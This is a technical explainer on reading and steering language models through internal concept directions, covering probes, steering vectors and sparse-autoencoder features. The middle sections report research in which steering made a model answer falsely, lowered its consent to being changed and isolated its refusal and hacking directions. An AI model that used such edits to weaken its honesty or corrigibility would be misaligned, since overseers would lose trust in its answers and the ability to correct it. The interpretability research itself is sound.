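# Steering and inspecting language models through their internal concepts

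## Activations, concepts and faithful interventions

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text it receives. Some patterns in those numbers correspond to things a person can name, such as a website address, a switch into French or a medical emergency. Researchers inspect a model by reading these patterns, and they steer it by changing the patterns while the model runs, which changes what it writes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case from 2024, in which Anthropic researchers found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening that pattern turned the model's output towards the bridge.

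If changing a named pattern inside a model makes it start writing about bridges, the change has clearly affected its output. It is less clear whether the change alters the model's reasoning in the way the pattern's name suggests, or only makes a family of words more likely. To distinguish these, we need to know where in the computation a concept could be represented and what would count as identifying it correctly.

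### From a token to a score

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers called its embedding. Given the unfinished sentence "He had crushing chest pain, so she called an", the model predicts the next token from the last position, that of "an". At first, the list for that position holds little more than the identity of the word "an", which is little help in predicting what follows.

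The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention module brings in information from other positions, here from "chest" and "pain". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what has gathered at this one position. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as two steps for every layer:

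h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (new) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call the running total h the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory in which different parts of the network store and retrieve information. Since every step is an addition, the activation at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. That makes it sensible to ask how much one component contributed to the total. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the sums slightly less tidy in practice.)

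After the last layer the model turns the activation into scores. It stores a list of weights W for each token in its vocabulary, multiplies the activation by those weights entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is that token's logit:

logit(y) = h · W(y)

A final function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7. If the layers have worked correctly, "ambulance" has a high logit and "orchestra" a low one.

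### A variable and its description

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, Guide Labs, 2026) defines a concept as a pair. The first part is a variable (an activation, an embedding or a single dimension) that the model uses to produce its output and that someone can alter. The second is a description for people to read, which in this paper consists of a short label, a sentence and a set of characteristic words. A description qualifies if someone who knows the subject can use it to tell whether the concept is present in a piece of text. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly and allow for concepts that humans have no name for. The narrower definition suits steering, because a person has to pick the concept by name.

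An account of a model can correctly predict the effect of an intervention without fully describing what the intervention changes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An account of this model could predict perfectly how the output changes when someone turns the variable down, but that person would also be changing something about gender and couldn't tell from the label.

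Something similar happens in real models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features, which are entries in a large dictionary of patterns that a separate network learns from a model's activations. They picked features that were much more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, the usual grounds for labelling a feature "reasoning". Then they took text with no reasoning in it and inserted a few of the tokens that each feature responded to most. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the selected features. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, which were either non-reasoning text that activated the feature or paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

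A feature that mostly detects the word "wait" would easily pass the original selection. Steering with it could make a model write "wait" more often and look more reflective without changing how it reasons. Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring that a feature not respond to surface wording at all, and a feature that fails it may still be a decent detector on ordinary text. But anyone steering with the feature needs to know whether it tracks reasoning itself or only text that looks like reasoning.

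### Concepts as directions

A concept's variable could in principle be a single number in the activation. In the residual stream there is little reason to expect that. No operation there singles out the individual entries of the list, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space of possible activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts do lie along directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote it as a sum, in which each feature present in the input contributes its strength s times its own direction d:

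h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah split the idea that models represent concepts as directions into two claims. The first is that a concept's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction, so the more strongly a text concerns an emergency, the further its activation extends along the emergency direction. The second is that concepts combine by addition, so an emergency described in French gives the emergency direction plus the French direction. Olah distinguished both claims from the idea that every concept takes up exactly one dimension, which *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) had challenged by reporting that models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

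Much of the practical toolkit depends on these two claims. If a concept's strength is represented by length along its direction, then the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If concepts combine by addition, then adding a multiple of the direction should strengthen the concept without changing the others. Both methods work cleanly only when the directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues argued that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. If so, each measurement also picks up faint traces of other concepts.

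How far the hypothesis holds depends partly on what one looks for. Lee and colleagues argue that it becomes testable only once researchers specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the dataset. Their example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers used to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers labeled the stones "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

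### Readable, used, and true to its name

Three claims about a concept direction need separate evidence: that the concept can be read from the activations, that the model uses it, and that changing it changes the output in the way its name suggests. People who find a concept direction tend to conflate these claims.

The standard tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them. A good score shows at most that the information is present. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers therefore give words random labels and check whether the probe learns those too.

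Removing information from a model can show whether the model uses it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance dropped. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the task depended on that property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, put numbers on the gap. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, in a setting where the prompt told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. They broke its activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked those features twice: once by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The top hundred on each list had only 12 features in common. Then the researchers removed features and counted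 changed answers:

- Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features gone, and 27% with 54 gone.
- Removing equally many features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, though it disturbed the probe's own reading far more.
- Removing random features flipped 1%.

When the rankings were built on half the statements and tested on the other half, the difference narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. So the two lists differ a good deal, but the probe's list included some features the model uses.

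The same experiment shows that a feature's name can mislead. On 800 statements, removing the "truth features" changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" 4 times, and the model became no more accurate. This fits with the features working as evidence for answering "True". Their name might lead readers to expect a change in the model's honesty, which would not readily explain the result.

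Information that a probe can read may also have almost no effect on a model's behavior. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models published with snapshots from throughout their training. At the earliest snapshot, a probe could already read the target variable almost perfectly in every size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, there was no clear difference. In four, all at early snapshots, the effect was significantly in the wrong direction. In one it was in the right direction, which is about as many as chance would produce. Xun deliberately used the mildest kind of steering, a single addition at a single layer, so more elaborate methods remain untested. Still, the result counts heavily against assuming that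 a direction that is good for reading a variable is also good for steering it.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues start from accounts of a model's concepts that score each concept for its contribution to the output. They call such an account faithful when it meets two conditions.

Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone performs it. One works out from the scores alone how much a logit should change, then runs the altered model and measures how much it did change. The two figures must differ by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance:

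|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

An intervention is valid if training has prepared the model for the altered state. If someone replaces a word with a symbol that never appeared in training, the output shows how the model extrapolates to nonsense and reveals little about the word's role. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues ask that edits stay within the range of strengths the model has produced, or use values sampled during training. This safeguard is fairly weak, because an edit can still give a concept an ordinary strength in a context where that concept never occurs.

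Whether an account is faithful in this sense always depends on which interventions we consider and how much error we allow. An account can be faithful for small edits at the last layer and badly wrong for large edits at earlier layers.

An invented example illustrates the check, using the earlier text "she called an" and a final activation of only three numbers. Suppose the concept "medical emergency" has the direction (1, 0, −1) and is present with strength 0.8, and everything else in the activation adds up to (0.5, 1, 1). The full activation is then (1.3, 1, 0.2). The weights for "ambulance" are (2, 1, 0), and those for "electrician" are (0, 1, 1).

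The concept contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the logit of "ambulance" and 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 to that of "electrician". The account therefore predicts that removing the concept, with everything else held fixed, will lower the first by 1.6 and raise the second by 0.8. Removing it leaves the activation (0.5, 1, 1), and the scores can be computed afresh:

| Token | Logit before | Predicted change | Observed change | Logit after |
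|---|---|---|---|---|
| ambulance | 3.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 2.0 |
| electrician | 1.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 2.0 |

Before the edit, "ambulance" was about eleven times as likely as the alternative, and afterwards the two were equally likely. The agreement is exact here because the only operations after the edit are multiplication and addition.

Suppose someone makes the same edit ten layers earlier. Attention modules in the later layers can still use "chest" and "pain" from the sentence to write some of the concept back. If they restore half of it, the logit of "ambulance" falls by only 0.8. Agreement then fails at a tolerance of 0.1, even though the analysis of the final layer contains no mistake.

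Or suppose the edit stays at the final layer but has a strength of 8, when the strength never exceeded 1 in training. The observed rise for "ambulance" would match the predicted 14.4, so agreement holds. But validity fails because training never prepared the model for such a state, and the text it goes on to write may not reliably show what the concept does at normal strength.

Neither condition tests whether the variable's name is accurate. If the variable were just as active in sentences about burglaries and house fires, "medical emergency" would be the wrong label, even though every figure in the table would still be correct. Madsen and colleagues set three further conditions for calling a model interpretable, including that the description be accurate.

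How much of this needs checking by experiment depends on where the concept came from. Researchers can collect examples with and without a property and derive a direction from the difference in their activations. They can also train a sparse autoencoder on the activations and search its dictionary for a feature that seems to match the concept. Or they can train the language model itself to predict named concepts and use those predictions in computing its output, as Guide Labs does. Guide Labs researchers argue that methods applied after training may succeed but cannot guarantee agreement in advance.

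## Deriving a concept direction from labelled examples

Someone with text that shows a property, and similar text that lacks it, can get a candidate direction out of a model in an afternoon. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for urgency. She writes pairs of messages that differ in urgency and in as little else as possible, such as "Come at once, the pipe has burst" and "Come by this week, the pipe drips". She runs the model on each message and saves the activation at one layer and one token, often the last. From the two sets of activations she computes a direction v, which researchers call a steering vector. Then she picks a layer, some token positions and a strength α, and while the model writes she changes the activation at those places:

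h (new) = h + αv

The model's weights stay the same, and setting α to zero restores the original behaviour. A negative α should make the text calmer. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider family of methods for reading such directions and using them for control.

### The first results

The approach took shape over a few months in 2023. In June, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make open models more truthful. They trained a probe on each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module) to tell true answers from false ones. They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs towards the true answers as the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, this raised the Alpaca model's combined score for true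 and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) derived a vector from just one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and added the result to the activations of GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, as it generated text. When they added the vector at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Another vector, made from "Love" minus "Hate", turned a completion of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love.

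Zou and colleagues derived an honesty direction by telling a chat model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another, then taking the direction between the resulting activations. When they subtracted this direction, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain produced the false answer that the highest mountain is not in the Himalayas. Adding a fixed direction raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's TruthfulQA score only slightly, from 31.0% to 34.1%. Computing a new vector for each input raised it to 47.9% but took more than three times as much computation.

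*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, December 2023) used a format that many later papers copied. Each pair of prompts repeats the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and the vector is the average difference in the model's activations over many pairs. For corrigibility (here, consenting to be changed), adding the vector to a 13-billion-parameter model raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test, lowering the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60 when added and to 0.56 when subtracted. Its effect was clearer when GPT-4 rated free-form answers.

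### Four ways to compute the direction

Write dᵢ for the difference between the two activations in pair i, positive minus negative. With N pairs, the difference in means is:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

Averaging the differences between paired positive and negative activations takes little compute. Without pairs, one can subtract the average of the negative group from the average of the positive group. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that no other fixed vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. The proof doesn't cover how later layers process the shifted activations, but in Im and Li's tests the average difference also gave the best accuracy on all seven behaviours.

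A linear probe gives a second candidate. It estimates the probability that an example has the property, and its weights w serve as the direction:

P(property) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)), with v = w

The probe's weight vector w separates the two groups well, and its accuracy can be measured. But the direction that best separates the groups may not be the best one for moving an activation from one group to the other. Suppose one entry of the activation differs by only 0.1 on average between the groups but hardly varies within each group, while another differs by 3 and varies by 10. The probe will give more weight to the first entry, while the difference in means will point mostly along the second. When Li, Patel and colleagues compared the two directions on TruthfulQA, steering with the probe weights raised the combined score from 30.5% to 34.8%, and steering with the difference in means raised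 it to 42.3%.

The third option is the first principal component of the differences, meaning the direction along which they vary most. With d̄ for their average:

v = the unit vector that maximises the sum of (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

Principal component analysis is appealing because it can find a direction without labels. Zou and colleagues could pair up texts without knowing which showed more of the concept, then use a few labels to settle which way the direction points. Im and Li object that if every pair differs by exactly the same shift, the differences don't vary, so there is no first component to find. On real data, they found components nearly perpendicular to the shift they wanted. But their definition of the method omits a step that Zou and colleagues use for functions such as honesty, which is to flip the sign of every other difference before the calculation. The differences then vary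 along the shared shift, so if that shift is identical in every pair, the method recovers its line exactly. Im and Li's objection therefore holds for unflipped differences but is much weaker for the original method.

Finally, one can learn v by gradient descent. Take prompts x and responses y that show the concept, freeze the model, and look for the vector that makes those responses most likely:

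minimise over v: −log P(y | x, with h + αv in place of h)

Each training step computes how a small change in the activation would lower this loss and adjusts v accordingly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) gives the gradient for v as α times the gradient that reaches the activation. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also describes a preference-based objective, under which the steered model should assign a higher probability to the response with the concept than to a neutral one. The advantage of learning v is that it optimizes the output directly. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), learning can give strong control but requires more training effort, sacrifices some interpretability and adds settings to tune. The vector's meaning is also less certain, because training favors any v that makes the target text more likely, whether or not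 it works through the concept.

### When the topic leaks in

All four methods also pick up any other differences between the two groups of examples. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers. The first is 1 for urgent text and 0 for calm text, and the second is 2 for medical text and 0 for everything else. Our researcher got most of her urgent messages from a hospital, so 90% of the urgent messages are medical, compared with 10% of the calm ones.

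mean of urgent messages = (1, 0.9 × 2) = (1, 1.8)

mean of calm messages = (0, 0.1 × 2) = (0, 0.2)

v = (1, 1.8) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 1.6)

If both groups had contained equal shares of medical text, v would have been (1, 0). The skewed v points more towards medicine than urgency. Its cosine with the medical axis is 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Now she steers a calm message about train times, with activation (0, 0), at the final layer. The word "immediately" has output weights (1, 0) and "hospital" has (0, 1). The last two columns give how much likelier each word becomes, relative to a word with weights (0, 0):

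| Strength α | Steered activation | "immediately" | "hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | (2, 3.2) | 7.4 times | 25 times |

Increasing the strength makes the leak worse. The vector mixes urgency and medicine in the same proportion in both rows, but the softmax takes "hospital" from about 1.35 times as likely as "immediately" to 3.3 times as likely. At strength 2, both numbers also exceed anything in the examples, and the edit is no longer valid in the sense Madsen and colleagues require.

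If she knows the medical direction u, here (0, 1), she can subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v − (v · u)u = (1, 1.6) − 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1, 0)

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested the same problem in real models. For ten concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their basic direction ran from the average over all concepts to the average for the target concept. The skew lowered its steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept, relevance and fluency. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Using topic labels to subtract the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

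Because most people won't have topic labels, Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need them. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept's examples vary a lot and other concepts' examples vary little, and it scored 0.543. The unwanted topic must appear among the other concepts, because otherwise the method can't identify it as unwanted.

Ordinary datasets can also mix concepts unintentionally. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) extracted separate vectors for hacking, explosives, trafficking, misinformation and refusal from one safety dataset, where a difference in means gives a single vector. A vector can also pick up the answer format. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector meant to represent logical reasoning can instead represent a preference for the label "entailment". Panickssery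 and colleagues found that their activations always separated by whether the answer letter was A or B, so their vectors would have included the letter if the desired answer had always been A.

### Which activations to use

A researcher who wants a direction for emoji-heavy writing would naturally average activations over text full of emoji. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this habit on three open models and 20 targets, including mentioning cats, sounding angry and refusing to answer. They kept the rest of the pipeline fixed and varied only the text they ran the model on and the tokens they read. An output counted as a success if it showed the target and stayed readable. The average success rates were:

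| Text the model processed | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The natural choice performed worst, and the best source was the point just before the model would start writing an emoji-heavy answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations from when the model is about to produce the behaviour, and that activations recorded afterwards mostly reflect that it has already happened.

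The score of 0.426 in the middle row seems to conflict with this account, since those texts do contain answers. They argue that a model halfway through an angry answer is also preparing to continue it, so an average over the answer includes some of that preparation. To test this, they used 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, where the work is over once the answer appears. Activations from before the answer steered far better on these tasks than averages that included it. They also computed a direction from the moments before an answer and removed it from the vectors built on instruction, question and answer, which lowered the success rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.527 to 0.334. What remained still steered to some extent, so the trace has some use.

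In the same study, Ye and colleagues improved the method with little extra compute. The activation just before an answer also holds information about the question and the chat format, so for each example they ran the final question and the opening of the reply again without the instruction and demonstrations, and subtracted the resulting activation. With simple averaging on Gemma-2-9B, success reached 0.863, compared with 0.601 when they subtracted ordinary negative examples.

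These success rates overstate how well all the methods work, because each is the best result over a grid of layers and strengths. When the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another, reading the last token before the answer still beat averaging over answers by 0.20 to 0.29. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. The pattern is also in some tension with contrastive activation addition, which reads activations at the answer letter, when the choice is already in the text. However, a single letter is very different from a full written answer, and the comparison didn't include a method that reads from one.

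### Choosing a layer and a strength

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 of the 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model. Many researchers have since started near the middle, but that default can fail. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B towards particular entities at the middle layer, which had no effect in either model. Billa found better layers by applying the model's output weights to each layer's activations and measuring how well they already pick out the right words. Across 24 concept families and five models, the peak of this measure predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Steering at the layers chosen this way did redirect the completions. *TopoSteer* (2026) also avoids trial runs, and scores layers by the geometry of the activations used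 to build the vector.

Strengths are hard to compare between papers because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) solves this by giving strength as a share of the activation's usual length:

relative strength = length of αv / length of h

The search covered all 224 combinations of 28 layers and eight strengths from 5% to 50%. Control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but higher strength also made the text less coherent.

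Coherence can drop quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-in-means vectors to sixteen layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once and collected 313 responses at each strength. All 313 passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tried multipliers from −20 to 20 on learned vectors and found a stable range of only −2 to 2. Too much strength can also make a model evasive. As Li, Patel and colleagues increased the strength of their truthfulness vector, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

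In practice, people set a minimum for coherence and look for the strongest effect that still meets it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a typical search. It tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two candidate layers, with five questions each, and keeps the setting that shows the trait most strongly while coherence averages at least 75. Then it searches around that setting in steps of 0.1. Five questions is very few, and the search tests for fluency and visible effect, so a direction that encodes a leaked topic could also pass.

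### Directions on new data

A direction that reflects the format of its training examples should do badly on examples from other sources. For *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected 44,387 texts from 337 public datasets, covering 94 targets such as mathematical reasoning or toxicity, with at least two independent benchmarks per target. For each target, they built a direction from all but one of the benchmarks and tested whether it could tell texts in the held-out benchmark from texts without that label. They scored this by AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

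Over 12 models, the difference in means averaged 0.814, logistic regression (a standard linear probe) 0.808 and the first principal component 0.764. These averages are slightly inflated because they use each method's best layer. Scores also varied widely by concept. Directions for mathematical reasoning reached 0.98 on unseen benchmarks, while those for abstract rule induction scored 0.51 and those for reasoning about graphs 0.49.

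Averaging activations over more benchmarks helps. For each of 16 targets, the researchers split the benchmarks into two groups and averaged the activations in each group. They then tried to match the two averages that belonged to the same target. They found the right match 20.6% of the time with one benchmark per group and 33.9% with three, compared with 6.25% by chance. Accuracy improved for all 12 models.

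A high score on an unseen benchmark is weaker evidence for a concept than it appears. Much of what carries over may be wording, because two benchmarks on the same subject tend to share vocabulary. In a harder version of the test with all 94 targets, matching by activations was right 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for counts of words and word pairs, which use no language model, and 1.0% for random groupings. Some of the corpus is also odd: "Social pragmatic alignment" scores 0.91, but its sample record contains only a pointer to a file.

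Steering gives a separate test of whether a direction depends on the examples used to derive it. Li, Bai and colleagues repeated the hallucination experiment of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2, replacing its 1,000 training pairs with 1,000 records from a public benchmark but keeping the same layer and vector length. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in either training set, moving from negative to positive steering changed the probability of incorrect answers by 0.134 with the original vector. With the new vector, the change had the same sign and was 78% as large, at 0.105. A similar swap for refusal also kept most of the effect. For these two behaviours at least, the direction does not depend on one hand-made set of examples.

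## Finding and choosing a sparse-autoencoder feature to steer

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces tens of thousands of unnamed directions, which a researcher then searches for one that fits the concept she wants. She doesn't have to choose the concept in advance and write contrasting pairs of texts, as she would if she worked from labelled examples. However, she has to work out what each direction represents, and one that seems to fit may steer the model badly.

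### How training produces features

An SAE is a small network that turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z and then tries to rebuild h from that list. The part that computes the strengths is the encoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each row of the weights W_enc works much like a probe for one feature. The function σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most strengths to zero. The simplest version, ReLU, zeroes every negative value. TopK keeps only the k largest values, and JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

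ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the λ term penalises using many features or strong ones. TopK can omit the λ term because it already limits the number of active features. The loss doesn't measure what the features mean or what the model writes. Researchers hope that training the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately from a few directions will find the directions the model itself uses.

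In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU. One SAE, with roughly 160 features active per token, explained 85% of the variance in the activations.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all common ones, so an SAE may have no feature for a rare concept.

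### From activating texts to a label

To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, find the passages where the feature is most active, and describe what they have in common. Language models now do most of this work. In the procedure Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote a short description. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then saw the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. The share of correct guesses is the feature's interpretability score. Random guessing would give 0.5, and features from a fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

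This test is easier than it sounds, because the inactive passages are random. A feature that responds only to the word "court" could easily pass the test with the label "legal language". Like a probe's accuracy, the score doesn't measure how the feature affects what the model writes.

Labels can also come from people. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured the share of each post's tokens on which each feature was active, and matched features to the tags that this share best predicted. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the best matches and scored the results on AxBench, a steering benchmark. On several forums, the scores roughly matched the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small added weight matrices. Features with labels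 from a public catalogue did much worse. Part of the gain may come from the tags being simple concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them.

### Adding, clamping and multiplying

Once she has chosen a feature, our researcher can add its direction d to the activation, as with any steering vector. She can also set the feature's strength to a fixed value, which is called clamping, or multiply its current strength. To clamp or multiply, she encodes the activation, changes the feature's entry in z and decodes the result.

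But the decoded activation differs from the original even if she leaves z alone. The difference, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, and for the SAE that explained 85% of the variance it holds the other 15%. If she replaces the whole activation with the rebuild, she deletes that part at every token, along with any concepts it carried. Jørgensen and Hansen follow Anthropic's method and avoid this by computing the error beforehand and adding it back after the edit. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels out:

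h (new) = h + (new strength − old strength) × d

All three interventions therefore move the activation along the same line. They differ in how far they move it, which can depend on how strong the feature already was. The cells below give the strength after each edit:

| Intervention | Feature absent (0) | Feature present (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Clamp to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 9 |

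Multiplying can amplify a topic that is already there but cannot introduce one. Clamping to zero ablates the feature.

Some researchers leave out the reconstruction error and pass only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the rest of the model. Any change in the text then combines the effects of the changed feature and the missing error. Separating them requires a control run that passes on the reconstruction with no feature changed.

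### The Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower

In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online with its Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to a high value. The demo, called Golden Gate Claude, kept bringing up the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. Anthropic withdrew it after 24 hours. The feature was in a middle layer of the model. In the accompanying research, Anthropic clamped features to five to ten times their highest value in ordinary text.

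A later reproduction, which steered a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, toward the Eiffel Tower, needed a lot of tuning. A search of a public catalogue found 19 features for the tower, including only one clear match in layer 15 of 32. That feature's strength never exceeded 4.77 in the catalogue's reference text. At a steering strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the model was asked for business ideas, however, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 it clearly mentioned the tower.

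The best steering strength tested was roughly half the usual length of the activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's ordinary maximum. On 400 prompts, this setting scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept, fluency and instruction-following. Instructing the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer scored 1.67. Clamping the feature instead of adding it brought the tower into more answers without making the text worse. A lower sampling temperature (0.5) and a mild penalty on repeated tokens (1.1) reduced repetitive loops. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers helped only slightly, perhaps because the features were redundant.

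For this feature, Anthropic's range would be strengths of about 24 to 48, but the small model almost always broke down above 20. Claude 3 Sonnet may tolerate stronger steering because it is larger, or the bridge feature may have been unusually well suited to steering. Outsiders can't check because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights aren't public. Both demos also used strengths above their feature's highest activation in ordinary text, so neither edit is valid in Madsen and colleagues' sense.

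### Features that recognise and features that drive

An Eiffel Tower feature might be active because the text has just mentioned the tower or because the model is about to mention it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which mainly promote particular words in what it writes.

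They measure both roles with a list of 20 tokens, which they get by applying the model's output weights to the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers add ten times the strength of the prompt's most active feature to the feature under test. They then find the listed token that now ranks highest as the next word. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary:

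P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

If amplifying the feature makes "hair" the most likely token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. If the highest-ranked listed token is 25,000th out of 250,000, with a probability of one in a million, the score is practically zero.

Two features from Gemma-2 show the difference. One in layer 22, with forms of "hair" at the top of its list, had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". The other, in layer 8, responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model eventually kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering had changed the model's apparent input, so the result was not what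 the feature's label would lead someone to expect.

Features with high input scores are mostly in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores are mostly in the last third. Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both, even though many people steer there. The low output scores may partly reflect how the score is defined, because a feature that changes an intermediate step in the model's reasoning without favouring any fixed set of words would score low.

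Filtering features by output score helps. Without a filter, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Keeping only features that scored above 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while filtering at random made no significant difference. Some of this gain comes from favouring late layers, where unfiltered features already averaged about 0.8. The test is also partly circular, because the same word list is used to compute the score and to measure success.

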